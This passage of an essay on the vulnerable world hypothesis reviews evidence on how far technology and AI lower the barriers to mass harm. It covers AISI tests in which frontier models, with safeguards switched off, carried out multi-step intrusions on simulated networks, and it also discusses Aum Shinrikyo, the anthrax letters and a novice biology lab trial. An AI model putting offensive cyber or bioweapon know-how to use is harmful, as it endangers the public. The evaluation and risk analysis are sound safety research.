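In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the simulation. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, and AISI found that it also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10.

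An open-weight model soon managed the first of these. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, introduced Kimi K3 in July, a little over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts, and that Moonshot later released the weights. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put the model significantly below the latest frontier models, both on this network and at developing exploits. The lag looks longer if catching up requires equal reliability rather than a single success.

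Neither simulated network had security staff, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. On a real network, a security team might notice the intruder at the fifth step and shut it out, and being able to perform the other 27 steps would then be no use. The tests measure skill and labour, but they leave out most of the difficulty of avoiding detection. They also leave out the work of breaking in, because they begin with the attacker already inside the network.

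AISI has since made the test harder. Its "Zero Energy" network has strong access controls, automated protection on its machines and no deliberately planted way in for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A misconfigured router also made the start easier than AISI intended, and one of the usual Windows protections was off for technical reasons.

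This network still had no human or AI team responding to the attack. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, said the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. He also noted the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. An attacker who can choose among thousands of organizations can avoid the best defended ones.

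Taking over one company's network is also far from devastating civilization. These tests are useful to the vulnerable world argument mainly because they show how fast a scarce skill can become cheap to obtain, in a field where researchers can measure the change repeatedly and safely.

### The price of a token and the price of a result

Developers usually charge for language models by the token, so falling token prices are the easiest sign that AI is getting cheaper. What an attacker pays for a result also depends on how many tokens each attempt uses and how often an attempt succeeds:

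cost per success = (price per token × tokens per attempt) / chance of success

A model with cheap tokens can be expensive to use if it needs many of them or usually fails. The table compares costs using AISI's figures, at the developers' advertised prices. The first cost column is for a full simulated attack of 100 million tokens, so it reflects the price per token. The second is for tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

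| Models | Cost of 100 million tokens | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

DeepSeek's tokens were about 71 times cheaper than those of the older Claude model, but its solved tasks were only about 45 times cheaper, a 98 per cent fall in the price of the same result in about five months. GLM-5.2's tokens were only 1.8 times cheaper, but its solved tasks were 2.5 times cheaper, a 60 per cent fall in about four months. These falls are large, but they apply to tasks that the cheaper model could already do perfectly.

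On harder tasks, the cost per success depends mostly on how often the model succeeds. A run that costs $46 and succeeds one time in ten costs $460 per success, and a low price per run doesn't help if the model never succeeds. GLM-5.2 was cheaper to run, but it stalled about a third of the way through "The Last Ones" and so completed only part of the attack.

A newer model can cost more per token and still make an attack cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against "Zero Energy" used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security. That is about $2.30 per million tokens, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 cost about 85 cents per million on the earlier network. But GPT-5.6 Sol could not complete the attack, and GPT-6 Astra cost $429 per success. The median time also fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4.

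### Biology and the cost of skill

In biology, the price of reading DNA has fallen the most. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022. The cost fell by an average of about 44 per cent a year, although much of the drop came in a short period after 2007, when laboratories adopted a new generation of machines.

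Writing DNA has become cheaper much more slowly than reading it, or sequencing. Made-to-order genes cost several dollars per base (one letter of the genetic code) in the early 2000s and less than ten cents by the late 2010s. Writing became perhaps 100 times cheaper, compared with almost 200,000 times for reading. The better-known fall in sequencing costs is therefore a poor guide to what people can make.

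The best-known cost figure for making a virus comes from vaccine research. The virologists Ryan Noyce and David Evans and their colleague Seth Lederman described in a 2018 paper how they had reconstructed horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is probably extinct in nature and is not known to harm people. The work reportedly cost about $100,000 and took around six months. A World Health Organization advisory committee concluded that it had not required exceptional knowledge or much money or time.

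A small group could easily afford that sum, but it was the cost to a laboratory that had studied this family of viruses for years. The team already had the skill and equipment, and it didn't need to hide its work because the research was legal. A beginner would have to pay for skill, equipment and concealment. Free synthetic DNA would have saved the team part of its $100,000, but a beginner would still not have known how to do the work.

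AI could make this knowledge even easier to get. Specialists scored 38 per cent on AISI's biology questions, and models have since far surpassed them. By 2025, AISI had also found models better than PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. These skills go beyond textbook knowledge, and models may replace some of what a supervisor teaches. But someone still has to do the laboratory work by hand, whereas in hacking an AI agent could do the whole job on a computer. A chatbot's advice may therefore help a beginner in the laboratory much less than its test scores suggest. A 2026 laboratory trial set out to measure how much it helps novices.

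## What small groups and lone attackers have managed so far

In 2018, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had yet to see anyone produce a data series showing that individuals could do more and more harm with guns, germs, planes, hacking or the like, as people in the tech world were warning. He was responding to an early version of Bostrom's paper in the Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. If technology is making mass destruction easier, one might expect small attackers to be getting deadlier already.

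### Deaths per attacker

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, proposes in The Technium's *Myth of the Lone Villain* that a person working alone today can't kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. Weapons experts told him that one person could kill several hundred people, whether with old means such as fire or new ones such as drones. Attacks with higher death tolls involve more participants. The 19 hijackers of September 11 killed about 150 people each. By Kelly's figures, the atomic bombs killed between 100,000 and 400,000 people and the Manhattan Project employed 130,000, which is about 0.8 to 3 deaths per person involved.

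Kelly describes this as basic research to check a hunch. Some of the best-known attacks of the past century are consistent with it.

| Attack | Attackers | Victims killed | Killed per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bath, Michigan, 1927 | 1 | 44 | 44 |
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | 2 | 168 | 84 |
| September 11, 2001 | 19 | 2,977 | 157 |
| Daegu, South Korea, 2003 | 1 | 192 | 192 |
| Norway, 2011 | 1 | 77 | 77 |
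| Germanwings Flight 9525, 2015 | 1 | 149 | 149 |
| Nice, 2016 | 1 | 86 | 86 |
| Las Vegas, 2017 | 1 | 60 | 60 |

These few famous cases can't show how deadly a typical attack is or whether attacks are becoming more common. The table also leaves out people who helped without taking part, such as the planners of September 11. But a rise in the harm one person can do ought to appear first in the worst attacks, and there is no clear rise over these 90 years. None of the attacks depended on a recent invention.

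The futurist Anders Sandberg, whom Hanson quotes, looked at weapons instead of attacks, using the military historian Trevor Dupuy's index of how many people a weapon could kill in theory. The scores rise faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but per dollar the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons score about the same. The heavier weapons also need large support teams, and Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors do. A reader of Overcoming Bias replied that a thief does not pay what a weapon cost to build. This objection is strongest for things that people can copy, such as the weights of an AI model.

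Kelly thinks that killing many people at once is so complicated that it takes many helpers, and that the more helpers a project needs, the more resistance it meets. In a later update to the essay, he grants that AI may be able to replace the helpers, but answers that society could use the same AI to identify and block attackers. He may be right, but this is a new argument. His original one relied on the attacker's need for other people, and AI agents can already do hacking work that used to require a skilled accomplice.

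### Aum Shinrikyo

Few murderers want to destroy a city, so death tolls alone are weak evidence of what a determined group could do. The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo is more informative, because it wanted weapons of mass destruction and spent years trying to make them.

Shoko Asahara founded the cult Aum Shinrikyo in the 1980s. By 1995, it had roughly 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia, and common estimates put its assets at hundreds of millions of dollars or more. It recruited science graduates and built laboratories on its own land. Much of what outsiders know about the weapons work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo*, by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011). According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, the research drew on extensive interviews with key members, including some on death row. These members know more about the work than anyone else, but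 they may have misremembered events or played down their own part.

The cult's biological programme failed, even though Seiichi Endo, who led it, had graduated from veterinary school and then studied viruses and genetic engineering at Kyoto University. From 1990, the cult tried to produce botulinum toxin and later anthrax, and it released what it had made in and around Tokyo several times. There are no confirmed cases of illness from these releases. The toxin probably had little or no potency, and the anthrax belonged to a vaccine strain that does not make people ill.

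The cult's chemical programme did kill people. In June 1994, members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, hoping to kill judges who were hearing a case against the cult. Eight people died, one of them 14 years later, and more than 500 others were harmed. On 20 March 1995, ten members took part in releasing sarin on three lines of the Tokyo subway during the morning rush hour. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016) gives a toll of 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured. Other counts give 14 deaths, and some put the injured at about 1,000, probably because the higher figure includes everyone who went to hospital. On either death count, the subway attack killed fewer than two people per attacker, even without counting the people who made the sarin.

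Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, attributed the difference between the two programmes to the kind of skill each needed. He said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). This makes chemical weapons more accessible to terrorists. But unlike a contagious disease, they don't multiply after release, so a group has to make and deliver everything it uses. Killing 15 per cent of humanity with sarin would therefore take a vast industrial effort.

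All this happened in a rich country with little crime and a capable police force. In 1989, members of the cult murdered a lawyer who opposed it, along with his wife and baby son, and the police took almost six years to solve the case. After the Matsumoto attack, the police first suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims. Police pressure did eventually make the cult rush. It expected a raid in March 1995 and attacked the subway partly to disrupt the investigation. The hastily made sarin was impure, which probably saved many lives.

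Aum is therefore good evidence that some groups are willing to attempt mass murder, and that a well-run state can overlook one of them for years. It is also good evidence that money and science graduates were not enough to make a biological attack succeed in the 1990s. Aum's biological attacks failed because the work was too difficult, not because the police stopped them. If technology removes that difficulty, a similar group might succeed against similar policing.

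Many people at the time were more worried about bioterrorism. Between 1998 and 2005, US government agencies ran exercises in which terrorists spread smallpox or plague. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) dismisses these and similar exercises by private groups as ranging "from very highly exaggerated to hysterical". Aum, the best-funded group to try, had not made anybody ill with a biological weapon, which supports this judgement for terrorists of that period.

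### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill, and five of them died. The FBI spent years publicly investigating a scientist who turned out to be innocent. It eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had sent the letters and acted alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so the case never went to trial.

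The FBI relied partly on genetic evidence that linked the spores to a flask in Ivins's care. In 2011, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found that this evidence was consistent with the FBI's account but did not prove it. The committee said science alone could not establish where the spores came from. It did not assess the rest of the FBI's evidence or say whether Ivins was guilty. Methods have improved since 2001, but the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense still doesn't think the country is fully ready to identify who is responsible for the next biological attack, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

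If the FBI was right, one man killed people with a biological weapon, which Aum's whole biological programme failed to do. He had worked with anthrax for decades, and his employer, the US government, supplied the laboratory, the bacteria and a legitimate reason to handle them. He needed neither Aum's money nor a hiding place abroad.

The toll of five doesn't show how many people the sender could have killed if he had wanted as many deaths as possible. Some of the letters told the reader to take penicillin, which suggests that he cared more about causing alarm than about killing people.

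### Skill that people learn by practice

Ivins had what is often called tacit knowledge, which Aum lacked. This is know-how that is hard to write down or teach because people acquire it through experience. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses it to explain why biological weapons programmes so often disappoint their funders. She compares several state programmes with Aum's and argues that buying the equipment, hiring scientists and reading the literature isn't enough. Much of the skill belongs to teams, whose members learn by working next to people who already have it. Secrecy and bad management interfere with this learning, and Aum suffered from both. Endo had studied related subjects, but he could hardly ask outside specialists why his cultures were failing.

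The strength of this barrier depends on which skills an attacker needs. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) object that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They write for SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. By their estimates, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to carry out a whole procedure in the right order takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier but believe the simplest forms of misuse don't require it.

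In support, they point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that some 7,500 students a year enter a competition to engineer biological systems. These numbers show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work. But most of these students had teachers and no reason to hide their work, so their success is weaker evidence that someone could learn alone and in secret.

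### A trial with 153 beginners

The best evidence on people learning alone comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomized trial of whether AI could make up for a lack of laboratory skill. The trial ran between June and August 2025 with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant kinds of work. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models of the time without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

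The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks, which together modelled how researchers make a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. Staff gave participants safety training and a short course in using AI, but did not teach laboratory techniques or provide instructions for the tasks.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference is far too small to distinguish from chance.

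The group with AI did slightly better on most other measures. In growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the others completed each step but one. An analysis the researchers had not planned in advance pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have somewhat reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

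The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. The researchers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few people succeeded that the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. Other forecasts were also too high. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a record of accurate forecasting. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasts were 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it.

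The main result suggests that laboratory work was a serious obstacle, but the results for individual tasks are mixed. More than half of the participants without AI managed to grow cells, which was expected to be hard because it depends on manual skill and a trained eye. This suggests that basic technique is a weak barrier. Many more people failed to assemble DNA, although part of that task is done entirely on a computer.

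Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the AI group's notebooks and conversations to see what had gone wrong with the DNA task. The original study had recorded 56 people as choosing the right materials, but only 12 of them (21 per cent) succeeded, which suggested that manual work was the bottleneck. They found from the notebooks that only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt. The others had often gone wrong because the AI gave them bad advice. The success rate at the bench was therefore as high as 41 per cent, though that may be too optimistic for the rest of the group, since the 29 were probably abler than average. Some of the failures that had looked like a lack of skill were due to wrong information, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several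 of the same mistakes.

Beginners also struggled to get good answers out of the models. On a test of virology troubleshooting, experts averaged 22 per cent and beginners with AI scored 28 per cent, but recent models scored 55 to 61 per cent on their own, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes the same pattern on other computer-based tasks. Beginners with AI beat those without it on seven of eight benchmarks, but the models often did better alone. Beginners may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next. This obstacle could shrink quickly if models come to rely less on users to ask the right questions.

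Other evidence from real laboratories is scarce. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the human trials up to July 2026 and includes just two more of this kind, both from 2025, with eight and ten participants. Neither established a benefit. Paper exercises have given more worrying results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which AI without safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon, but describes the overall evidence as mixed.

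In some ways, the trial was easier than a real attempt. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project, and participants did not have to avoid the police. But they had only eight weeks of part-time work and used mid-2025 models. The trial is fairly good evidence that AI had not turned beginners into competent virologists by the summer of 2025, but it can't show what a persistent person could do with the models of late 2026.

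### What a clean record can establish

Bostrom attributes the historical record to luck and argues that a run of harmless inventions does not show what future ones will do. Simple arithmetic partly supports him. If small groups had a constant 5 per cent chance each year of devastating civilization, the chance of avoiding this for the 80 years after 1945 would be under 2 per cent, so the record is strong evidence against a risk that high. At 1 per cent a year, the chance would be about 45 per cent, so the record is only weak evidence against that level of risk. Yet a risk of 1 per cent a year amounts to a 63 per cent chance of devastation over a century.

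A believer in the hypothesis could add that if a past disaster had been bad enough, nobody would be here to study it. This argument is weak at Bostrom's threshold, because as many as 85 per cent of people would survive to record what happened.

The risk could change over time, and the vulnerable world argument predicts that it will rise. The rise could be sudden. The number of people a lone attacker can kill could stay in the hundreds for centuries, then jump to millions once an individual could make a contagious weapon, because the disease would spread on its own. Kelly doubts that a rogue scientist could make one, since testing it alone would be very difficult and dangerous. That is a reason to think such a weapon is hard to make today, but his historical law adds little support.

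If this reply means that no quiet period could count against the hypothesis, then the record can't count in its favour either, and its supporters need some other reason to think that the danger is growing. Hanson worries that "bad cases make bad law", and that extreme but unlikely scenarios are a poor basis for policy because one can imagine them on both sides. Measuring the obstacles attackers face is more informative than counting deaths. For hacking, AISI's tests come close to the series Hanson asked for, although they measure ability rather than harm. In biology, the trial by Hong and colleagues provides only one data point, and researchers would need to repeat it with newer models to show a trend.

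## The arithmetic of many capable people

A simple model can estimate how the risk would grow if many more people became capable of mass destruction. Suppose that N people could carry out a devastating attack if they chose to. Each has a chance *a* of trying in a given year, and an attempt that nobody stops succeeds with probability *s*. Policing stops a share *I* of attempts, called the interception rate. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is then

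λ = N × a × s × (1 − I)

If people decide independently and each is very unlikely to try, the chance that a year passes without a successful attack is e^(−λ). The chance of at least one is therefore

1 − e^(−λ)

Suppose there are one million capable people, each has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack in any given year, and their weapons always work. Without policing, the expected number of attacks per year, λ, is 1. Some years would have several attacks and others none, so the risk of at least one in a given year is 63 per cent. If the police stop 99 per cent of attempts, the yearly risk falls to about 1 per cent. But the expected number of attacks over a century is then 1, so the risk over that century is still 63 per cent. To keep the century's risk near 1 per cent, the police would have to stop 99.99 per cent of attempts.

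The required interception rate depends on how many attacks would succeed if nobody intervened.

| Expected successes a year without policing | Risk over a century without policing | Interception rate that keeps the century's risk near 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 100% | 99.99% |
| 0.1 | Almost 100% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 63% | 99% |
| 0.001 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | None needed |

The premise that only near-perfect prevention will avert devastation is therefore true only in the upper rows. In the top row, it would also be hard to know whether the police were good enough. They would have to stop about 30,000 attempts in a row before anyone could be 95 per cent confident that they missed fewer than one in 10,000, and only mock attacks could provide that many attempts.

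### People outside the system

So far, the model assumes that the same police watch everybody. Let *c* be the coverage, meaning the share of capable people who live where effective policing operates, and suppose that nobody polices the rest. Then

λ = N × a × s × [c × (1 − I) + (1 − c)]

Suppose that policing stops 99.99 per cent of attempts where it operates, but 5 per cent of the million capable people live elsewhere. Those 50,000 people account for 0.05 expected attacks a year, and the other 950,000 account for fewer than 0.0001, so 99.8 per cent of the expected attacks come from people beyond the reach of policing. The risk of devastation is about 4.9 per cent a year, which makes it almost certain over a century.

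Better policing in the covered countries would hardly change this. Even if they stopped every attempt within their borders, the yearly risk would still be about 4.9 per cent, the same as under a worldwide system that stopped only 95 per cent of attempts. Reducing the risk over the century to 1 per cent would require near-perfect policing of all but about 100 of the million capable people.

This is the strongest quantitative form of the case against fragmentation, because it shows how a few hold-outs could cancel most of the benefit of everyone else's surveillance. But coverage is a share of capable people, not of territory or governments, so a country with few trained scientists could opt out without adding much risk for others, unless capable people moved there. Most hold-outs would also have ordinary police. If the police stopped half of all attempts, the yearly risk in the example would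 fall to about 2.5 per cent, which is still far too high.

The calculation also assumes that one success is enough to cause devastation. If it took 100, the example's five per century would fall far short. The formula is also the same whether one government covers all the capable people or 200 governments cover them between them, so it does not show that only a central authority could make coverage nearly complete.

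### Why halving the danger may barely help

In this model, halving the number of people who would try also halves the expected number of attacks. That seems to conflict with Bostrom's estimate that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut individual-level risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. The results differ because he treats the size of the danger as unknown.

Bostrom supposes that a new technology makes it easy for an average person to kill at least a million people. He then treats the true figure as roughly equally likely to be a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive (a log-uniform distribution). Killing 15 per cent of humanity would take about 1,200 attackers if each killed a million people, but only 12 if each killed a hundred million. Because the number of attackers needed varies so widely, halving the number of people willing to attack would seldom prevent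 that many deaths.

The same reasoning works for expected attacks. Suppose the expected number of devastating attacks over a century could be anything from 0.001 to 1,000, with equal probability for each tenfold step. The average risk of at least one attack is then 54 per cent. Halving every value in the range lowers it only to 49 per cent, because an attack is still almost certain at the high end and was already very unlikely at the low end. Cutting every value a thousandfold would lower the average risk to about 6 per cent.

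Bostrom makes this argument against relying on changes to people's motives, but it applies equally to modest improvements in policing. Police who stop half of all attempts reduce the danger no more than halving the residual would. On this view, only measures that cut the danger by a factor of hundreds or thousands help much, and near-perfect policing is one of the few that might.

The conclusion depends on how high the range goes. If the expected number of attacks over the century could lie between 0.001 and 1, the average risk would be 11.5 per cent, and halving every value would lower it to 6.4 per cent, a reduction of 44 per cent. Bostrom's figure is small because his range includes very large dangers, and he bases the even spread on ignorance about future technology rather than on data. Someone who thinks the worst cases are unlikely has good reason to value modest measures.

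Bostrom also allows for an early period in which a technology still requires special equipment and training. For a few years, perhaps only biologists in one type of laboratory could use it. Screening applicants to those laboratories more closely could then reduce the risk substantially and give governments time to prepare other defences.

### How long civilization might last

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses a similar model to help explain why astronomers have found no signs of life elsewhere. If E people or groups can each end civilization, and each does so with probability P in any year, the chance of surviving *y* years is

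(1 − P)^(E × y)

The median lifetime is then about 0.7/(E × P) years. P covers accidents as well as malice, and good defences reduce E. Sotos sets the present value of E at about 2, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia.

To see how far biotechnology might raise this number, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for articles on genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015. He found about 1.56 million author names, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more articles. He argues that a few innovations could quickly raise E to 10,000. If each of those people had a one-in-ten-million chance of ending civilization in a given year, the median lifetime of civilization would be about 700 years, but the risk would reach 1 per cent after ten years. He also imagines a future in which a million hospital workers routinely engineer viruses to treat cancer. To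 keep the risk under 1 per cent for a decade, each worker's yearly chance of ending civilization would have to be below one in a billion.

Growth in the number of capable people shortens these times. If E grows by 1 per cent a year, a median lifetime of 600 years falls to about 190.

The weak point is the link between the PubMed count and E, because the count covers people who publish on genetics, whereas E includes only those who could make a civilization-ending weapon and deliver it. Sotos acknowledges that far fewer people engineer organisms, and the technique he has in mind has not been discovered. He has no data for P either. His results show how much civilization's lifetime would depend on E and P, but they are not a forecast.

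Estimates of how long civilization would survive also depend on the endpoint chosen. Sotos describes Cooper's 2013 model, in which each of 10 billion people has a one-in-ten-million chance each year of releasing an agent that kills about half the population. Cooper found that humanity would last 8,000 years on average before falling below 4,000 people. But the same inputs imply an initial rate of about 1,000 attacks a year, so civilization would be devastated by Bostrom's threshold within days. Extinction presumably takes much longer because each attack also kills potential attackers, which reduces the rate of attacks until births can keep up with deaths.

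### Biohackers, postdocs and governments

Both models treat capable people as interchangeable, but some have far more money, skill and help than others. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, ask whether the greater biological danger comes from the many weak actors or the few powerful ones. They divide the path from intention to attack into steps, all of which an actor must complete. More powerful actors are more likely to complete each step but are much rarer.

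Sandberg and Nelson find that if an attack happened, a powerful actor would probably be responsible, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the likelier source. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 amateurs and one state programme all attempt an attack, and each amateur has a 10 per cent chance of completing any given step, while the programme has a 90 per cent chance. If the attack takes one step, about 100 amateurs would be expected to succeed. If it takes ten independent steps, almost certainly none would, while the programme would still have about a 35 per cent chance.

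| Steps | Expected successes by the amateurs | Expected successes by the state |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.81 |

Removing three steps makes the amateurs a thousand times as dangerous and the state only slightly more so. This supports the worry that cheap tools could shift the danger from governments to individuals fairly suddenly. But the steps may not be equally hard, and Sandberg and Nelson also find that the hardest step limits what actors can achieve the most.

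In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, the biosecurity researcher Montague (2023) argues that by far the hardest step in creating a new agent capable of a global catastrophe is finding out how it will spread. Spread depends mostly on an organism's hosts and surroundings, so he thinks designers could not predict it from the organism alone and would have to test it under realistic conditions, which is slow and expensive. He concludes that only a well-funded programme that set out to cause harm could produce such an agent. He therefore thinks governments should look for the traces that such large programmes leave, instead of trying to control everyone who works in biology.

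If Montague is right, the number of capable people in the formula is tiny, and the biological threat comes mainly from states. His argument is plausible, but he did not measure the difficulty, which he puts at tens of thousands to tens of millions of times that of earlier steps. His argument also covers only one kind of weapon, while the vulnerable world hypothesis concerns every technology that people might invent.

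Powerful actors also need a reason to attack. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports no evidence that any state programme has tried to build a biological weapon that would threaten humanity's existence. It warns that deterrence could give states a reason to build one if politics became less stable or the treaty banning biological weapons broke down.

### How many people would try

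Bostrom guesses that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. That is a share of the population, but the formula uses a yearly rate. If a million capable people include one such person, who makes one attempt in a forty-year career, the expected number of attempts is 0.025 a year instead of 1, and the yearly risk without policing is 2.5 per cent. This is much lower than in the first example, but the risk over a century is still 92 per cent, and police would have to stop 99.6 per cent of attempts to reduce that to 1 per cent.

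The same distinction weakens one of Sotos's claims. He says that his estimates are a best case, because lifetimes would be shorter if some people were much more likely to act than others. A single capable person who was certain to act would end civilization at once, but such a person may not exist. Suppose that one person in ten million is certain to act and everyone else is certain not to. A group of 10,000 capable people then has only a 0.1 per cent chance of including such a person, and this chance rises only as new people join. If each of the 10,000 instead had a one-in-ten-million chance of acting every year, the risk over a century would be almost 10 per cent.

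People can also cause a catastrophe without wanting one. In *Agential Risks*, the philosopher Torres (2016) points out that a dangerous tool needs somebody to misuse it, "through error or terror". In a magazine article, *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) imagines people who each have a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing a doomsday button by accident. About 460 of them would create a 99 per cent chance of disaster each decade. Error could therefore be a greater danger than terror, since it does not require unusual motives. But the example assumes that everyone already has a finished weapon. Most biologists who could make a dangerous organism never would, so they could not release one by mistake.

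In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) distinguishes four goals: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, starting an apocalyptic war and causing human extinction. Many dangerous people and groups have only one of these as their ultimate goal. Achieving any of them could pass Bostrom's threshold, so counting only people who want everyone dead would underestimate the residual. Torres gives historical examples of each goal, and *Who shapes global risk* describes two earlier papers by Torres as attempts to catalogue the kinds of people and groups that could destroy the world. Torres's examples show that the residual is not empty, but they don't establish its size.

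There is a reasonable case that very few people would want to cause a catastrophe. Most terrorists use violence for goals such as territory or a change of policy, which they could not achieve by killing everyone. Governments can also bargain with some of these groups. People who want destruction for its own sake are much rarer, and they may struggle to attract money and competent allies. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues instead that large numbers of people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available, and that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because it was too difficult.

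The historical record cannot settle this disagreement. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, an account of discussions among Swiss life scientists, reports the view that research had been misused on a large scale only once, in the anthrax letters of 2001, although many of the tools had existed for years. Whoever sent the letters probably did not want mass deaths, but Aum Shinrikyo did.

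If Aum is the only such case in the past 50 years, the best estimate is one serious attempt every 50 years. With a weapon that always worked and no policing, that rate would mean an 86 per cent risk over a century. But one case is so little evidence that the true risk could be anywhere from about 5 per cent to near certainty. The rate might also rise with the number of capable people, or once a weapon was known to work.

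### When desire, skill and timing are linked

The formula multiplies an average chance of trying by an average chance of success. This overstates the risk if the people who want to attack are less able than other capable people. If half of all capable people would succeed if they tried, but only one in ten of those who would try, the formula gives five times too many successful attacks. Severe mental illness, for example, might make someone more willing to kill and less able to finish a long project.

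People who can make the weapon could also be more likely than others to want to use it. Sotos considers someone who learns the necessary skills specifically to end civilization. Such a person would be rare in the general population but more common among those who had learned to make the weapon. A group like Aum can also combine its leader's desire with its members' skills. Screening laboratory staff would miss anyone who acquired the skills elsewhere.

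Attempts are probably not independent either. Bostrom expects that one nuclear attack by an individual would make people everywhere aware of the possibility, and that more of them would then choose it. If a single attack is enough for devastation, the imitators come too late to matter. Clustering can even lower the risk in any one year, provided that the average number of attacks stays the same. For example, if successful attacks average one a year, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 63 per cent if they are independent, but about 10 per cent if they come in bursts of ten, because most years then pass without a burst.

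For weapons that destroy one city at a time, imitation is much more dangerous. A country might recover from one attack every few years, but not from dozens in a month, when police and hospitals would be overwhelmed. Police would then intercept a smaller share of attempts just as the number of attempts rose. Policing might also change that number, since fear of arrest could deter some people and repression could drive others to attack.

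## Preventive policing and mass surveillance

If many people could each cause a catastrophe, police might have to stop 99.99 per cent of attempts. No police force today comes close to that rate for any serious crime. Bostrom describes a system that he thinks might achieve it, although he does not recommend building the system.

### The High-tech Panopticon

The original panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate without the inmate knowing. In Bostrom's high-tech version, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. He chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of all the ways a government could use such a device.

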